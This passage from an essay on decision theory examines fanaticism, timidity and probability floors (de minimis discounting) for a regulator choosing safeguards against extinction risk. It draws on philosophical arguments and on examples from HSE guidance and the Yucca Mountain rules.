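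- **Non-transitivity** is holding that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. It means denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

The only possible responses are to deny that a larger reward can always make up for a tiny drop in probability, to deny that "better than" is transitive, or to accept recklessness. If a larger reward can always make up for the drop, a finite number of steps leads from certainty down to any probability above zero. If "better than" is also transitive, the long shot at the end is better than the sure thing at the start, which is recklessness.

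The argument also applies to harms. A 99.9 per cent chance of ten deaths seems worse than one certain death, and repeating such trades leads to a minute chance of an immense disaster that also seems worse than one certain death. A regulator who counted only the 8 billion people now alive would run out of possible victims before the tenth step, when the probability was still above 99 per cent. Smaller steps would make the series longer, but for someone who multiplies deaths by probability, the probability couldn't fall below about 1 in 8 billion, where a risk to everyone is as bad as one certain death. The trilemma applies fully only if harms can keep getting worse, for example because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing.

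### What timidity costs

The natural way to be timid is to limit how good or bad anything can be. Suppose that ten billion years of happy life are already very close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone with this limit must choose the first bet, because the extra happy years count for less than the extra second of misery. The limit was meant to deal with tiny probabilities, but it leads to this strange choice even when each outcome has a probability of one half.

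A limit on total value also makes distant events relevant to local decisions. If wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the universe may already be near the limit, and then greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would hardly matter. This is hard to believe. Beckstead and Thomas think limits are even less plausible for harms, since another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad because many others have come before it. Their point about harms matters to a safety regulator, whose job is to prevent them.

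Non-transitivity would make it impossible to put safeguards in order, for the same reason that the cyclic rankings Stefánsson found in the lexical model do.

Being unsure which theory is right may not help either. Suppose a regulator has some confidence in several theories, each of which ranks options by the expected value of its own utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. If the regulator also ranks options by expected utility, and goes along with the theories whenever they all agree, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows that the regulator's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

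**u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ**

Because every weight α is above zero, the sum has no upper limit if any one theory's scores have none. So if any theory is reckless, the regulator is reckless too. This is a mugging at the level of theories, since a little confidence in one extreme view is enough to determine the decision. Beckstead and Thomas accept that the result could be a reason not to handle moral uncertainty this way. One alternative is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true.

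### The case for being a fanatic

The fullest defence of fanaticism is Hayden Wilkinson's 2022 article *In Defence of Fanaticism*. He argues that people have poor intuitions about tiny probabilities, and that rejecting fanaticism has even less believable consequences than accepting it does. Two of his arguments depend on what is happening in places we can't affect.

One argument combines two principles. Stochastic dominance says that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of success and more likely to reach some level. Separability says that what happens in places we can't affect shouldn't change which of our options is better. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives an example with five equally likely states of the world, where outcomes are measured in happy lives. We can choose either the sure thing or the long shot, and chance also determines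 how many happy lives there are in a distant galaxy.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot + galaxy | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing + galaxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the galaxy included, the sure thing gives an equal chance of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 lives. The long shot gives an equal chance of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000. By stochastic dominance, the long shot is better. By separability, it must also be better when we leave the galaxy out.

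A one in five chance is not a long shot, but the same reasoning works with any number of columns. With a million equally likely states, it shows that a one in a million chance of 1,000,001 lives is better than one life for certain. This is the smallest whole number of lives for which the long shot has the higher expected number. Someone who rejects fanaticism must therefore reject either stochastic dominance or separability, and this conclusion does not depend on the assumption that we should maximise expected value.

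The opponent might give up separability when events elsewhere are uncertain, but keep it when we know how they turned out. Wilkinson's other argument targets this reply. His example of background uncertainty is the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists still know little about. With the right kind of uncertainty about how well its people lived, the long shot is better by stochastic dominance. But the opponent also knows that, whatever years of research showed, the long shot would then not be better. Wilkinson thinks it would be absurd to make the opposite choice just because nobody has done the research yet.

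### The same principles turned against fanatics

These are strong arguments, but Russell shows that their principles can't all be true in general. He uses the St Petersburg lottery, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, the prize is 2 happy lives, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. A reduced lottery has the same chances but one life fewer in every prize. The full lottery is better by stochastic dominance. Separability then implies that a universe with a full lottery here and another in a distant galaxy is better than a universe with two reduced lotteries.

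But the results of lotteries can be linked. Suppose the two full lotteries depend on the same coin. A bonus coin then decides which reduced lottery, the one here or the one in the galaxy, pays just one life. The other pays one less than twice the full prize. The table shows how many lives result when the shared coin first lands heads on toss one, two or three.

| | Bonus heads: 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Bonus tails: 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
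|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lottery, in each place | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Reduced lottery here | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Reduced lottery in the galaxy | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two full lotteries | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Two reduced lotteries | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Each reduced lottery has the right chances: a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. Yet the last two rows are identical, so two full lotteries can't be better than two reduced ones. If the number of happy lives is all that matters, stochastic dominance and separability contradict each other, whether or not fanaticism is true.

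A fanatic can reply that the trouble comes from lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes, and limit separability to options with finitely many. This limited principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports fanaticism. Russell objects that we believed in separability because distant events seemed irrelevant, and that this reason doesn't depend on the number of prizes. Barrett adds that the limited principle may never apply in practice, because we can't entirely rule out that distant aliens once played a St Petersburg game.

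The Indus Valley argument has a similar problem. It assumes that if nothing we could learn would make one option better than another, it isn't better now. Russell proves that this assumption and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. For a fanatic, a St Petersburg lottery is better than any prize it could pay, since every prize is finite. By stochastic dominance, a slightly improved lottery is better than the ordinary one. But whatever prize the improved lottery turned out to pay, the fanatic would prefer an unplayed ordinary lottery to that prize, so the assumption implies that the improved lottery isn't better.

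This exposes a fanatic to a money pump, a series of offers that a person accepts one by one, ending up worse off than if they had refused them all. Kosonen, in *Tiny Probabilities of Great Value*, describes a version that works even on people who plan ahead. You hold a ticket for the improved lottery. After the draw, you will be able to pay $100 to exchange your prize for an ordinary ticket, and you know you will. Before the draw, someone offers to cancel that exchange for $50. You accept, paying $50 to keep a ticket you could have kept for free by declining both offers. The $100 could be any finite sum, because a fanatic values the ordinary ticket above every finite prize.

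Nobody could run such a lottery, because it would need an unlimited supply of prizes. Kosonen says it is debatable whether we can learn anything about finite cases from infinite ones. The infinite cases at least weaken the claim that principles nobody could reject require us to be fanatics, since fanatics can't fully satisfy those principles either. Russell declines to take a side and writes that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange".

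### Small probabilities and small differences

Most of this debate compares a sure gain with a small chance of a much larger one. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real decisions seldom take this form. He contrasts two choices. In the first, the options are a sure gain of 1 and a tiny chance (say, one in a million) of a huge gain.

| | Probability 0.999998 | Probability 0.000002 |
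|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1,000,000 |

In the second case, the huge gain has about an even chance of happening anyway. We can either improve things by 1 whatever happens, or make the huge gain slightly more likely.

| | Probability 0.499999 | Probability 0.500001 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1,000,001 | 1 |
| Better odds | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The option with the lower chance of a sure improvement has an expected value 1 higher in both tables. Someone who finds it fanatical to take the long shot in the first choice will probably also find it fanatical to choose the better odds of the huge gain in the second. But nothing in the second choice is improbable, and the two options' chances of the huge gain differ by only two in a million.

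Voting is like the second choice, because a candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning with or without your vote. Reducing existential risk is usually like this too, because humanity has some chance of surviving without a particular safeguard and still faces some risk with it. If the baseline risk is 5 per cent, safeguard A lowers it to 4.999 per cent. Tarsney thinks we describe such cases in terms of tiny probabilities because we focus on the difference we make, when we ought to care about how things turn out.

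Most safeguards in ordinary industry also make only a small difference to the probability of an accident. A second valve at a chemical plant, for example, lowers a risk that the first valve has already reduced but not removed. A regulator who wants to avoid fanaticism therefore needs a policy on small differences in probability, because a policy on small probabilities alone will not cover most of the decisions the regulator has to make.

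### Tarsney's impossibility result

Someone who follows the policy Tarsney calls general anti-fanaticism always prefers a particular sure improvement to shifting some small fixed probability, or less, from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the two outcomes are. For example, a regulator would be following this policy if it refused to spend $1 billion on any risk reduction below one in a billion, no matter how terrible the catastrophe.

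Tarsney proves that this policy conflicts with three principles:

- **Acyclicity.** If you prefer each option in a series to the one before it, you don't prefer the first to the last.
- **Minimal dominance.** You prefer a better outcome for certain to a worse outcome for certain.
- **No best or worst outcome.** Any outcome could be at least a little better, and any could be a little worse.

Four equally likely states are enough to show the proof, if we imagine someone willing to ignore a probability difference of one in four. The numbers are levels of well-being.

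| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step down the table adds 1 in every state and then takes away 5 in one of them. The person accepts every step because it gives them a sure gain of 1 in exchange for only a one-in-four chance of losing 5. After four steps, they have a certain 4 instead of a certain 5. By minimal dominance, they prefer option 0 to option 4, so their preferences form a cycle.

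For a person who ignores only differences below one in a million, the table would need a million states, but the result would be the same. The loss in each step could also be as large as we like. For a regulator, each step might be a decision to leave out one more safeguard because the saving is certain and the extra risk is negligible.

The three principles are much weaker than those in the arguments for fanaticism. The third, for example, doesn't require value to be unlimited, because outcomes could keep improving by smaller and smaller amounts. Tarsney thinks acyclicity is the only one anybody could plausibly give up. He admits that giving it up would matter less if the cycles were very long. Someone who ignores differences below 10⁻¹⁵ can avoid cycles of fewer than 10¹⁵ steps, so a swindler would find it hard to exploit them.

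The result also applies to two theories that people adopt to avoid fanaticism. One is tail discounting, which means largely ignoring an option's very best and very worst outcomes, up to some small total probability. If the risk of extinction is 50 per cent, extinction is too likely to ignore, so a small reduction in that risk counts for just as much as it would for someone who maximised expected value.

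With bounded utility, every outcome's score lies between a fixed minimum and maximum. Suppose extinction is fairly unlikely and the future will probably be excellent if we avoid it. Saving a life will then probably improve a world already close to the maximum, and so add almost nothing to its score. Reducing the risk of extinction shifts probability from a very low score to a very high one. A person with bounded utility may therefore prefer even a minute reduction in that risk to a life saved for certain. Both theories avoid fanaticism when the choice is between a certain good outcome and a small chance of a far better one, but they can be as fanatical as expected value in the kinds of choices a regulator usually faces.

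### Positions in between

Fanaticism is the view that rationality requires us to take some long shots, and anti-fanaticism is the view that it requires us to refuse some. Rationality might require neither, so Tarsney doesn't conclude that we should all be fanatics. Tarsney recommends that people who dislike fanaticism allow for incomplete preferences, in which someone neither prefers one of two options nor regards them as equally good.

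Such a person can act like an anti-fanatic for a long time without their choices forming a cycle. Suppose they begin with only one preference among the options in the table above, for option 0 over option 4. They may swap option 0 for option 1, then option 1 for option 2, then option 2 for option 3, treating each choice as settling what they prefer. By then they regard option 3 as at least as good as option 0, which they prefer to option 4, so they refuse to swap option 3 for option 4. Tarsney concedes that going this far might reflect an unreasonable attitude to risk, but he doesn't think it is obviously irrational.

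This is enough to answer the mugger, whose argument works only if refusing is irrational. It helps a regulator less in deciding what to require, because it may permit both buying safeguard E and leaving it out. Russell makes a similar complaint about an earlier theory of Tarsney's, in which stochastic dominance is the only rule for choosing under risk. He calls its rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", since it implies that accepting an extreme long shot is neither better nor worse than refusing it. However, a regulator that keeps records can apply the idea that past choices limit later ones. It could be free to refuse any one small safeguard but still have to consider how many it has already refused.

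Barrett takes a firmer line against fanaticism, which he thinks is so implausible that only very strong arguments could justify it. He thinks the existing arguments aren't strong enough. Some count only against particular alternatives to fanaticism, and the others count against fanaticism too. Full separability is a problem for everyone who accepts stochastic dominance and unlimited value. People who ignore small probabilities are open to money pumps, but fanatics are open to worse ones, in which they can lose any finite amount.

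His answer to the devil is that the line between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a few grains are not a heap. Similarly, no single cut of 0.1 per cent seems to make a probability negligible, yet a probability of one in 10²¹ is clearly negligible. British regulators already work with this kind of vagueness, since HSE can't say exactly when disproportion becomes gross.

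Barrett is drawn to a view on which we ignore tiny probabilities of *making* a huge difference. Suppose a charity would certainly save 1,000 lives, while a research project has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of leading to 10²⁷ happy lives. There is also a 1 per cent chance that those lives will exist whatever we do. Under ordinary tail discounting, we should fund the research, because the 1 per cent chance makes such an outcome too likely to ignore. Barrett thinks we should still choose the charity, because the research almost certainly won't change anything.

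Tarsney and Barrett disagree about what a decision-maker should care about. If only the final outcome matters, as Tarsney believes, it is hard to see why we should discount our own contribution to it. The gross disproportion test is closer to Barrett's view, because Δp measures the difference that one safeguard makes. But Barrett admits that his preferred view sometimes violates stochastic dominance. It also leads to circles, as we would expect from Tarsney's proof. Someone who keeps reassessing small differences from a new starting point can pay for several trades and end up where they began.

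### A rule that works only some of the time

A regulator may not need a theory that works in every possible case. Barrett compares decision theories that fail with extreme values to classical mechanics, which fails at extreme speeds but works well for ordinary objects. Tarsney notes that people who write about risk policy tend to treat ignoring small probabilities as a rule of thumb for regulators rather than a basic principle of rationality. No regulator will face a St Petersburg lottery or make 10¹⁵ decisions in a row, so a rule that fails only in such cases could still serve it well.

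The comparison is weak because people who deal with regulators have reasons to look for cases in which a rule fails. Engineers who use classical mechanics to design bridges don't face this problem. A rule that gives weight to every probability is open to Pascal's mugging. If a rule ignores small differences in risk, a company can exploit this by splitting one dangerous project into many parts, each with a negligible risk.

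Such a rule can also fail even when everyone acts in good faith, and long before the preferences form a cycle. A regulator that ignores any difference in probability below one in a million could reject 1,000 safeguards, each of which would have removed almost that much extinction risk, and so leave in place a risk of nearly 1 in 1,000. With V at $80 quadrillion, the expected loss is close to $80 trillion, even though every rejection followed the rule. The regulator could guard against this by keeping a running total of the risks it ignores, but the total would be reliable only if one regulator made all the decisions or several regulators shared their records.

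## Ignoring probabilities below a floor

A regulator with an infinite factor has to buy safeguard E if there is any chance that it helps, however small scepticism makes that chance. The simplest solution is a probability floor. The regulator picks a threshold, say one in a million, treats every probability below it as exactly zero, and calculates as usual. E's claimed probability of 10⁻¹² then counts as zero, so even an infinite loss adds nothing to the sum.

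In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli, the Swiss mathematician who devised the St Petersburg lottery, wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". With a floor of one in a million, only the first 19 prizes count, so the lottery is worth about 19 happy lives instead of infinitely many. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the rule in a 2019 article, *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, and named it Nicolausian discounting. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes the simplest version, in which we assume that outcomes below the floor won't happen, scale up the other probabilities to add up to one, and choose the option with the highest expected value.

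*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) tells a story that makes the rule attractive. Every fifty years, Satan offers humanity a toss of a biased coin. If it lands heads, he will create an unimaginable number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain until the next offer. The chance of getting even one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros), but Satan makes the prize large enough to compensate. People who maximise expected value accept every time, and almost certainly condemn humanity to a billion years of torture.

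A common argument for maximising expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run, because good and bad luck even out. Kosonen points out that this argument fails in Satan's case, where the long run is almost certain to be terrible. That is a reason to ignore probabilities as small as one in a googolplex, but the same reasoning could also justify ignoring the benefit of Safeguard A. It will almost certainly make no difference, since there is only a 1 in 100,000 chance that humanity would die out without it and survive with it.

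### Floors in existing regulations

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives the best-known British figure, putting the top of the "broadly acceptable" band at an individual risk of death of one in a million a year. HSE reasons that people already face a background risk of about one in a hundred a year, averaged over a lifetime, so an extra one in a million is extremely small by comparison. Many activities that carry such a risk also make life safer overall. Electricity, for example, kills people every year but also lights homes and runs life support machines.

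The duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable continues below this line, and HSE calls the figure a guideline, so it isn't really a floor. In the late 1990s, the public's annual risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the line, but HSE still took enforcement action because unscrupulous landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks.

Individual risk is also the wrong measure for extinction. If humanity had a one in a million chance of dying out each year, each person's risk would be one in a million, which looks broadly acceptable. But the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, or $80 billion if each death is valued at $10 million. HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents at industrial sites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. It also believes that society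 finds some consequences too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood", whereas a floor would ignore them if they were unlikely enough.

The American rule for Yucca Mountain, a site in Nevada for burying highly radioactive waste, sets a true floor. The Department of Energy (DOE) has to show that the repository would be safe, and its calculations must leave out any event with an estimated chance of less than 1 in 100 million a year. The rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Are there limits on what DOE must consider in the performance assessments?*

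The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote this standard and originally expressed it as a 1 in 10,000 chance over 10,000 years. It also wanted a higher cut-off for two narrower assessments, so that they would focus on the repository's likely behavior. EPA had warned that too much caution can bias an analysis and distract from the most important questions.

In 2008, the EPA extended the period for judging the repository's safety to a million years but kept the same annual probability floor (Federal Register 2008). An event just below the floor has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening over the original period, but nearly a 1 per cent chance over the new one. The rules require the DOE to consider climate change and corrosion in the later period, but still exclude very unlikely earthquakes and volcanic eruptions.

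### What the floor applies to

A regulator who adopts a floor for extinction has to decide which probability to compare with it. The obvious candidate is the baseline risk, meaning the chance of extinction from a given source. If the floor is one in a million, the regulator ignores any source whose baseline risk is lower. This excludes particle colliders, provided that the regulator trusts the physicists' estimates. It does not exclude AI, for which the estimates discussed earlier ran from 0.4 to 5 per cent. When a source's baseline risk is above the floor, the floor does not exclude any safeguard that is said to reduce that risk, including E if its proponents say that it guards against AI.

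The regulator could instead apply the floor to each pathway, but describing a pathway in more detail makes it less probable. A 5 per cent risk of extinction from AI, spread evenly over a century, comes to about 1.4 in a million for each day and 0.7 in a million for each half-day. The risk for each half-day is below the floor, so a regulator who treated each half-day as a separate pathway would ignore the whole 5 per cent.

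Ordinary risk assessments can have the same effect as dividing a risk by half-days, which nobody would do. If analysts distinguish 50 kinds of AI system, 40 industries and 50 ways of losing control, they have 100,000 pathways with an average probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. People will describe a pathway broadly, as "loss of control of AI", if they want the regulator to act, and narrowly if they don't. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists this dependence on description as one of four problems with excluding improbable states of the world. Another is that people who exclude a state ignore how improbable it is and how bad its outcome would be, so they are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

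If the floor applies to each safeguard's Δp, the result depends on how a safeguard is divided. A, B and C pass because each removes more than one in a million, and E fails. But suppose B is a programme of 100 steps, each of which costs $50 million and removes 5 × 10⁻⁷. B as a whole removes 5 × 10⁻⁵ and passes, but every step fails if assessed separately, even though each has a benefit of $40 billion, 800 times its cost. By rejecting every step, the regulator saves $5 billion and gives up $4 trillion in benefits.

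Conversely, bundling can get E past the floor. If E's proponents persuade the makers of A to sell the two together, the package removes 10⁻⁵ and passes. The regulator can catch this by assessing E separately, but a regulator who always assesses parts separately will reject B. The floor does not determine which measures count together as one safeguard.

A floor on Δp also ignores cost. A $1 million measure that reduces the probability of extinction by 5 × 10⁻⁷ falls below the floor, even though that reduction is 400,000 times the measure's break-even probability when D is 10. C clears the floor, and with an infinite disproportion factor it would still be mandatory if its price rose from $500 billion to $50 trillion.

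### Local and global risks

Risk analysts call a risk *de minimis* if it is too small to bother with, and they have long argued about whether such risks exist. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that no single probability threshold can suit every situation. The philosopher Martin Peterson had written that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² is negligible. But if 10²⁰ people each faced a risk of death that small, about 100 million would die, so the threshold must depend on how many people bear the risk.

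But the same people can form one large group or many small ones. Suppose a risk is negligible for each town but almost certain to kill someone in the country. A regulator who applies the rule town by town ignores a practically certain death. Judging the whole country at once avoids this, but Lundgren and Stefánsson think that to decide whether a new chemical's risk is negligible, the regulator would also have to consider everyone the chemical will ever affect and the other chemicals that companies are likely to introduce later. Nobody can do that, and a rule that requires it doesn't save effort, which was the purpose of ignoring small risks.

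For extinction, this dilemma comes from dividing up the causes rather than the population, since every town faces the same extinction. If each of 10,000 laboratories has a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of starting a pandemic that kills everyone, a regulator who licenses them one at a time can ignore them all, even though the combined risk is about 0.5 per cent. Keeping the running total suggested earlier for small differences in risk would help, but then the floor would no longer save work.

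Lundgren and Stefánsson's other objection is to ignoring small risks *completely*. A committee choosing paint for a playground asks an analyst to rank the options by health effects alone. Two paints are identical, except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance of this is below the floor, the analyst has to rank the paints as equal, although one is obviously better. For the same reason, the rule allows a company to leave out a safety measure that costs nothing.

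The analyst could use the ignored risks to break ties, a version of the rule that Kosonen calls lexical discounting. The analyst would then choose the safer of the two paints if they cost the same. But if the safer one cost even a penny more, there would be no tie to break, and the analyst would choose the cheaper one.

A floor can be a reasonable shortcut if tiny risks usually cost much more to remove than larger ones, because a regulator who ignored them would then reach roughly the same decisions as one who did the full calculation. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) quotes Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". They may well be right about ordinary hazards. With extinction, V is so large that even a very small reduction in risk can be worth far more than it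 costs, so the shortcut and the full calculation often lead to different decisions.

### Naive, state and tail discounting

Philosophers who defend the floor have tried to define more precisely what it excludes. Kosonen compares several versions, which raise much the same problems that the regulator faced.

Naive discounting ignores individual outcomes whose probability is below the floor. Like a floor on pathways, it gives results that depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. In a lottery with ten million tickets and a different prize for each, every prize has a probability of one in ten million, but every ticket holder is sure to win something. If the floor is higher than one in ten million, naive discounting ignores all the prizes and leaves no outcomes to calculate with.

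State discounting ignores states of the world, meaning the circumstances that determine each option's outcome, if their probability is below the floor. Apart from its cost, buying B changes the outcome only in states where B prevents extinction. Those states have a total probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, so they count, while the corresponding states for E have a probability of 10⁻¹² and are ignored. This amounts to a floor on Δp, and splitting B into 100 steps defeats it in the same way.

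Some people use reasoning of this kind to argue that nobody should bother to work on extinction risk, because no individual is likely to make a difference. Kosonen replies by imagining an asteroid on course for Earth and 10 million cheap defences, each with an independent 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of success. Launching them all has a better than 99 per cent chance of saving the planet, but someone who ignores such small probabilities and decides on each defence separately will launch none. Kosonen suggests asking instead whether everyone working on the problem together has a reasonable chance of making a difference. Her deliberately cautious estimate is that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce extinction risk by at least 1 in 100,000.

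It isn't obvious why an individual who can't control a group should care what it could do. A regulator is in a better position because it often decides on the whole programme. But if it assesses programmes as a whole, E can be included as part of one.

Tail discounting, which ignores a thin slice of probability at each end of the range from worst to best outcomes, doesn't depend on how finely we describe outcomes. Kosonen argues that extinction needn't be in either slice. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the future will contain more suffering than happiness, which would be worse than extinction. With a floor of one in a million, the lower slice contains only the very worst of those futures. Extinction ranks above that slice and below all the good futures, so it counts in full even if its probability is one in a billion.

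If extinction is instead the worst thing that could happen, a 5 per cent risk of it is far too large for the slice to remove. In both cases E's 10⁻¹² reduction in the risk counts. This should reassure people who fear that discounting would make governments neglect extinction, but it defeats the purpose of a regulator who adopted a floor in order to refuse E.

### Paying to avoid your own decisions

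Discounting also violates Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, a given chance of the first is better than the same chance of the second, as long as what happens otherwise is the same. People who violate Independence can be exploited by what Kosonen calls the Independence Money Pump.

Suppose a new technology has an even chance of proving feasible next year. If it does, a regulator will be able to spend $5 billion on a safeguard that removes 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ of extinction risk. That is above the floor, so a regulator with an unlimited disproportion factor will buy it. Today, however, the plan removes only 0.75 × 10⁻⁶, because the technology may fail. That is below the floor, so the regulator now sees the plan as an even chance of wasting $5 billion. It would pay $10 million today for a contract that prevents the purchase, although it could get the same result for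 nothing by not buying the safeguard next year.

One remedy Kosonen considers is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. The regulator would decide today not to buy and would keep to that decision next year. It would then refuse a safeguard that passes the regulator's test, because the safeguard would have failed that test a year earlier. Kosonen regards this money pump as a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities, but fanatics are also vulnerable to money pumps, as we saw earlier.

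Perhaps no version of the rule avoids all these problems. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for deciding which probabilities to ignore leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences. Letting the floor vary with the context brings back one problem or the other. Cibinel concludes that unless someone finds a workable general framework, we must either accept fanaticism despite its drawbacks or doubt whether there can be a theory of how people ought to decide.

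The regulator's case illustrates both halves of the dilemma. Tail discounting requires E, the fanatical verdict. Ignoring small differences in risk leads instead to cyclic preferences. Suppose the regulator gives extinction lexical priority but ignores differences in risk below one in a million, and engineers offer a series of cheaper and cheaper versions of A, each removing 10⁻⁷ less risk than the one before. The regulator prefers the cheaper version at every step. After 20 steps, the total difference is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the floor, so the regulator prefers the original to the last version, however much more the original costs. This is an example of what Tarsney proved about ignoring small differences in general.

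### Choosing the number

Even if the regulator knew what to apply the floor to, it would have to justify a floor of one in a million. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, the chance of a 56-year-old dying on a given day, because most people ignore that risk. Condorcet used a similar argument to reach 1 in 144,768. Monton thinks the choice is subjective, within reason. Peterson asked why we should ignore a lifetime risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ but not one of 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶.

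Two American agencies disagreed by a factor of ten about the second cut-off for Yucca Mountain. According to the Federal Register (2002), EPA wanted an event to count as unlikely if its annual probability was below 10⁻⁶, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), responsible for licensing the repository, preferred 10⁻⁵. EPA argued that people would find its figure less arbitrary because it was in the middle of the range between nearly certain and very unlikely events. The NRC replied that the figure was in the middle only on a logarithmic scale, and that being in the middle didn't justify it anyway. An annual probability of 10⁻⁶ comes to about 1 per cent over 10,000 years, and the NRC refused to call such an event likely.

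It matters that the floor is arbitrary, because a great deal depends on which side of it a case falls. With D at 10 and V at $80 quadrillion, the most that the regulator may have to spend on a safeguard jumps from nothing to $800 billion as Δp crosses one in a million. With an infinite factor, that maximum jumps from nothing to everything society has.

Defenders of the floor could avoid some of these problems by applying it to the total risk from an activity. The Yucca Mountain rules do something like this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Concepts* (2010) allows the DOE to exclude "event classes" if they are unlikely enough, and a class contains every event a common natural process could cause. All credible earthquakes belong to one class, so the DOE can't exclude them by treating each magnitude as a separate event. HSE similarly assesses all the chemical units a company controls on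 one site as a single activity. It also calculates risks for a hypothetical worker with a fixed pattern of exposure. Otherwise, an employer could keep each worker's risk low by regularly replacing its workers.

These conventions prevent the most obvious kinds of splitting because geologists agree on what an earthquake is and chemical sites have clear boundaries. It is less clear whether AI is one activity or thousands. If it is one, its total risk is far above the floor, so the floor excludes nothing. If each developer or each model is a separate activity, many may fall below the floor while their combined risk remains serious.

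Another suggestion is to base the floor on what people can measure. In one old version, a risk is negligible if nobody could later establish scientifically whether the harm had happened. Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat a counterexample by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, from starting levels of almost 0, 1 and 10 per cent. In the first case, doctors can identify the victims. In the second, researchers can tell from statistics that the substance caused about a third of the deaths, but not which ones. In the third, the extra deaths can't be distinguished from random variation. The added risk is the same in all three cases, so being hard to detect doesn't make it negligible.

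A better version would put the floor at the smallest probability that anyone can estimate with some confidence. Regulators would then have avoided the reversal over strangelets, because the limits before and after the correction would both have been below the floor. But the less scientists understood a danger, the more of it regulators could ignore. Lundgren and Stefánsson consider a more cautious rule that applies the floor only when analysts are confident in their figures, or raises it when they are, but they object that the same problems arise at each level of confidence that has a threshold. Analysts are so rarely confident in their figures for extinction that a floor requiring confidence might never apply.

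The philosopher Martin Smith has proposed a "normic" view, on which we may ignore a possibility if it is abnormal enough, whatever its probability. A win for any particular lottery ticket is improbable but not abnormal, since some ticket has to win. Dividing a risk into half-days therefore wouldn't make it negligible. However, a large collection of very abnormal pathways is only as normal as the most normal one in it, so the regulator could ignore the whole collection even if its total probability were substantial. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) gives three arguments against Smith's theory.

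Peterson himself thought that the limit was vague. There are clear cases on both sides and some in between that nobody can settle, which would explain why experts can't agree about one in a million. A regulator needs something more definite, and could use a gradual floor that gives small probabilities less weight as they shrink. For example, it could multiply each Δp by the weight

**w = Δp ÷ (Δp + 10⁻⁶)**

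The weight is nearly 1 for probabilities well above one in a million, one half at one in a million, and close to zero far below that.

| Safeguard | Δp | Weight | Risk reduction that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, assessed whole | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.98 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| B, in 100 steps | 5 × 10⁻⁷ each | 0.33 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ in total |
| E | 10⁻¹² | 0.000001 | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| E, after raising its claim | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.002 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |

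The permitted cost no longer jumps at any point. Splitting B into steps now removes about two-thirds of its benefit instead of all of it, and each step still easily passes at a factor of 10. E fails even after its proponents raise their claim to 2 × 10⁻⁹, which would have been enough without the weights. For E to pass, they would have to claim about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 28 million.

All of this requires D × V to be finite. A gradual floor never reduces the weight of a small probability to zero, so an infinite factor still makes E mandatory. A regulator with an infinite factor most needs a floor, and has to use a sharp one.

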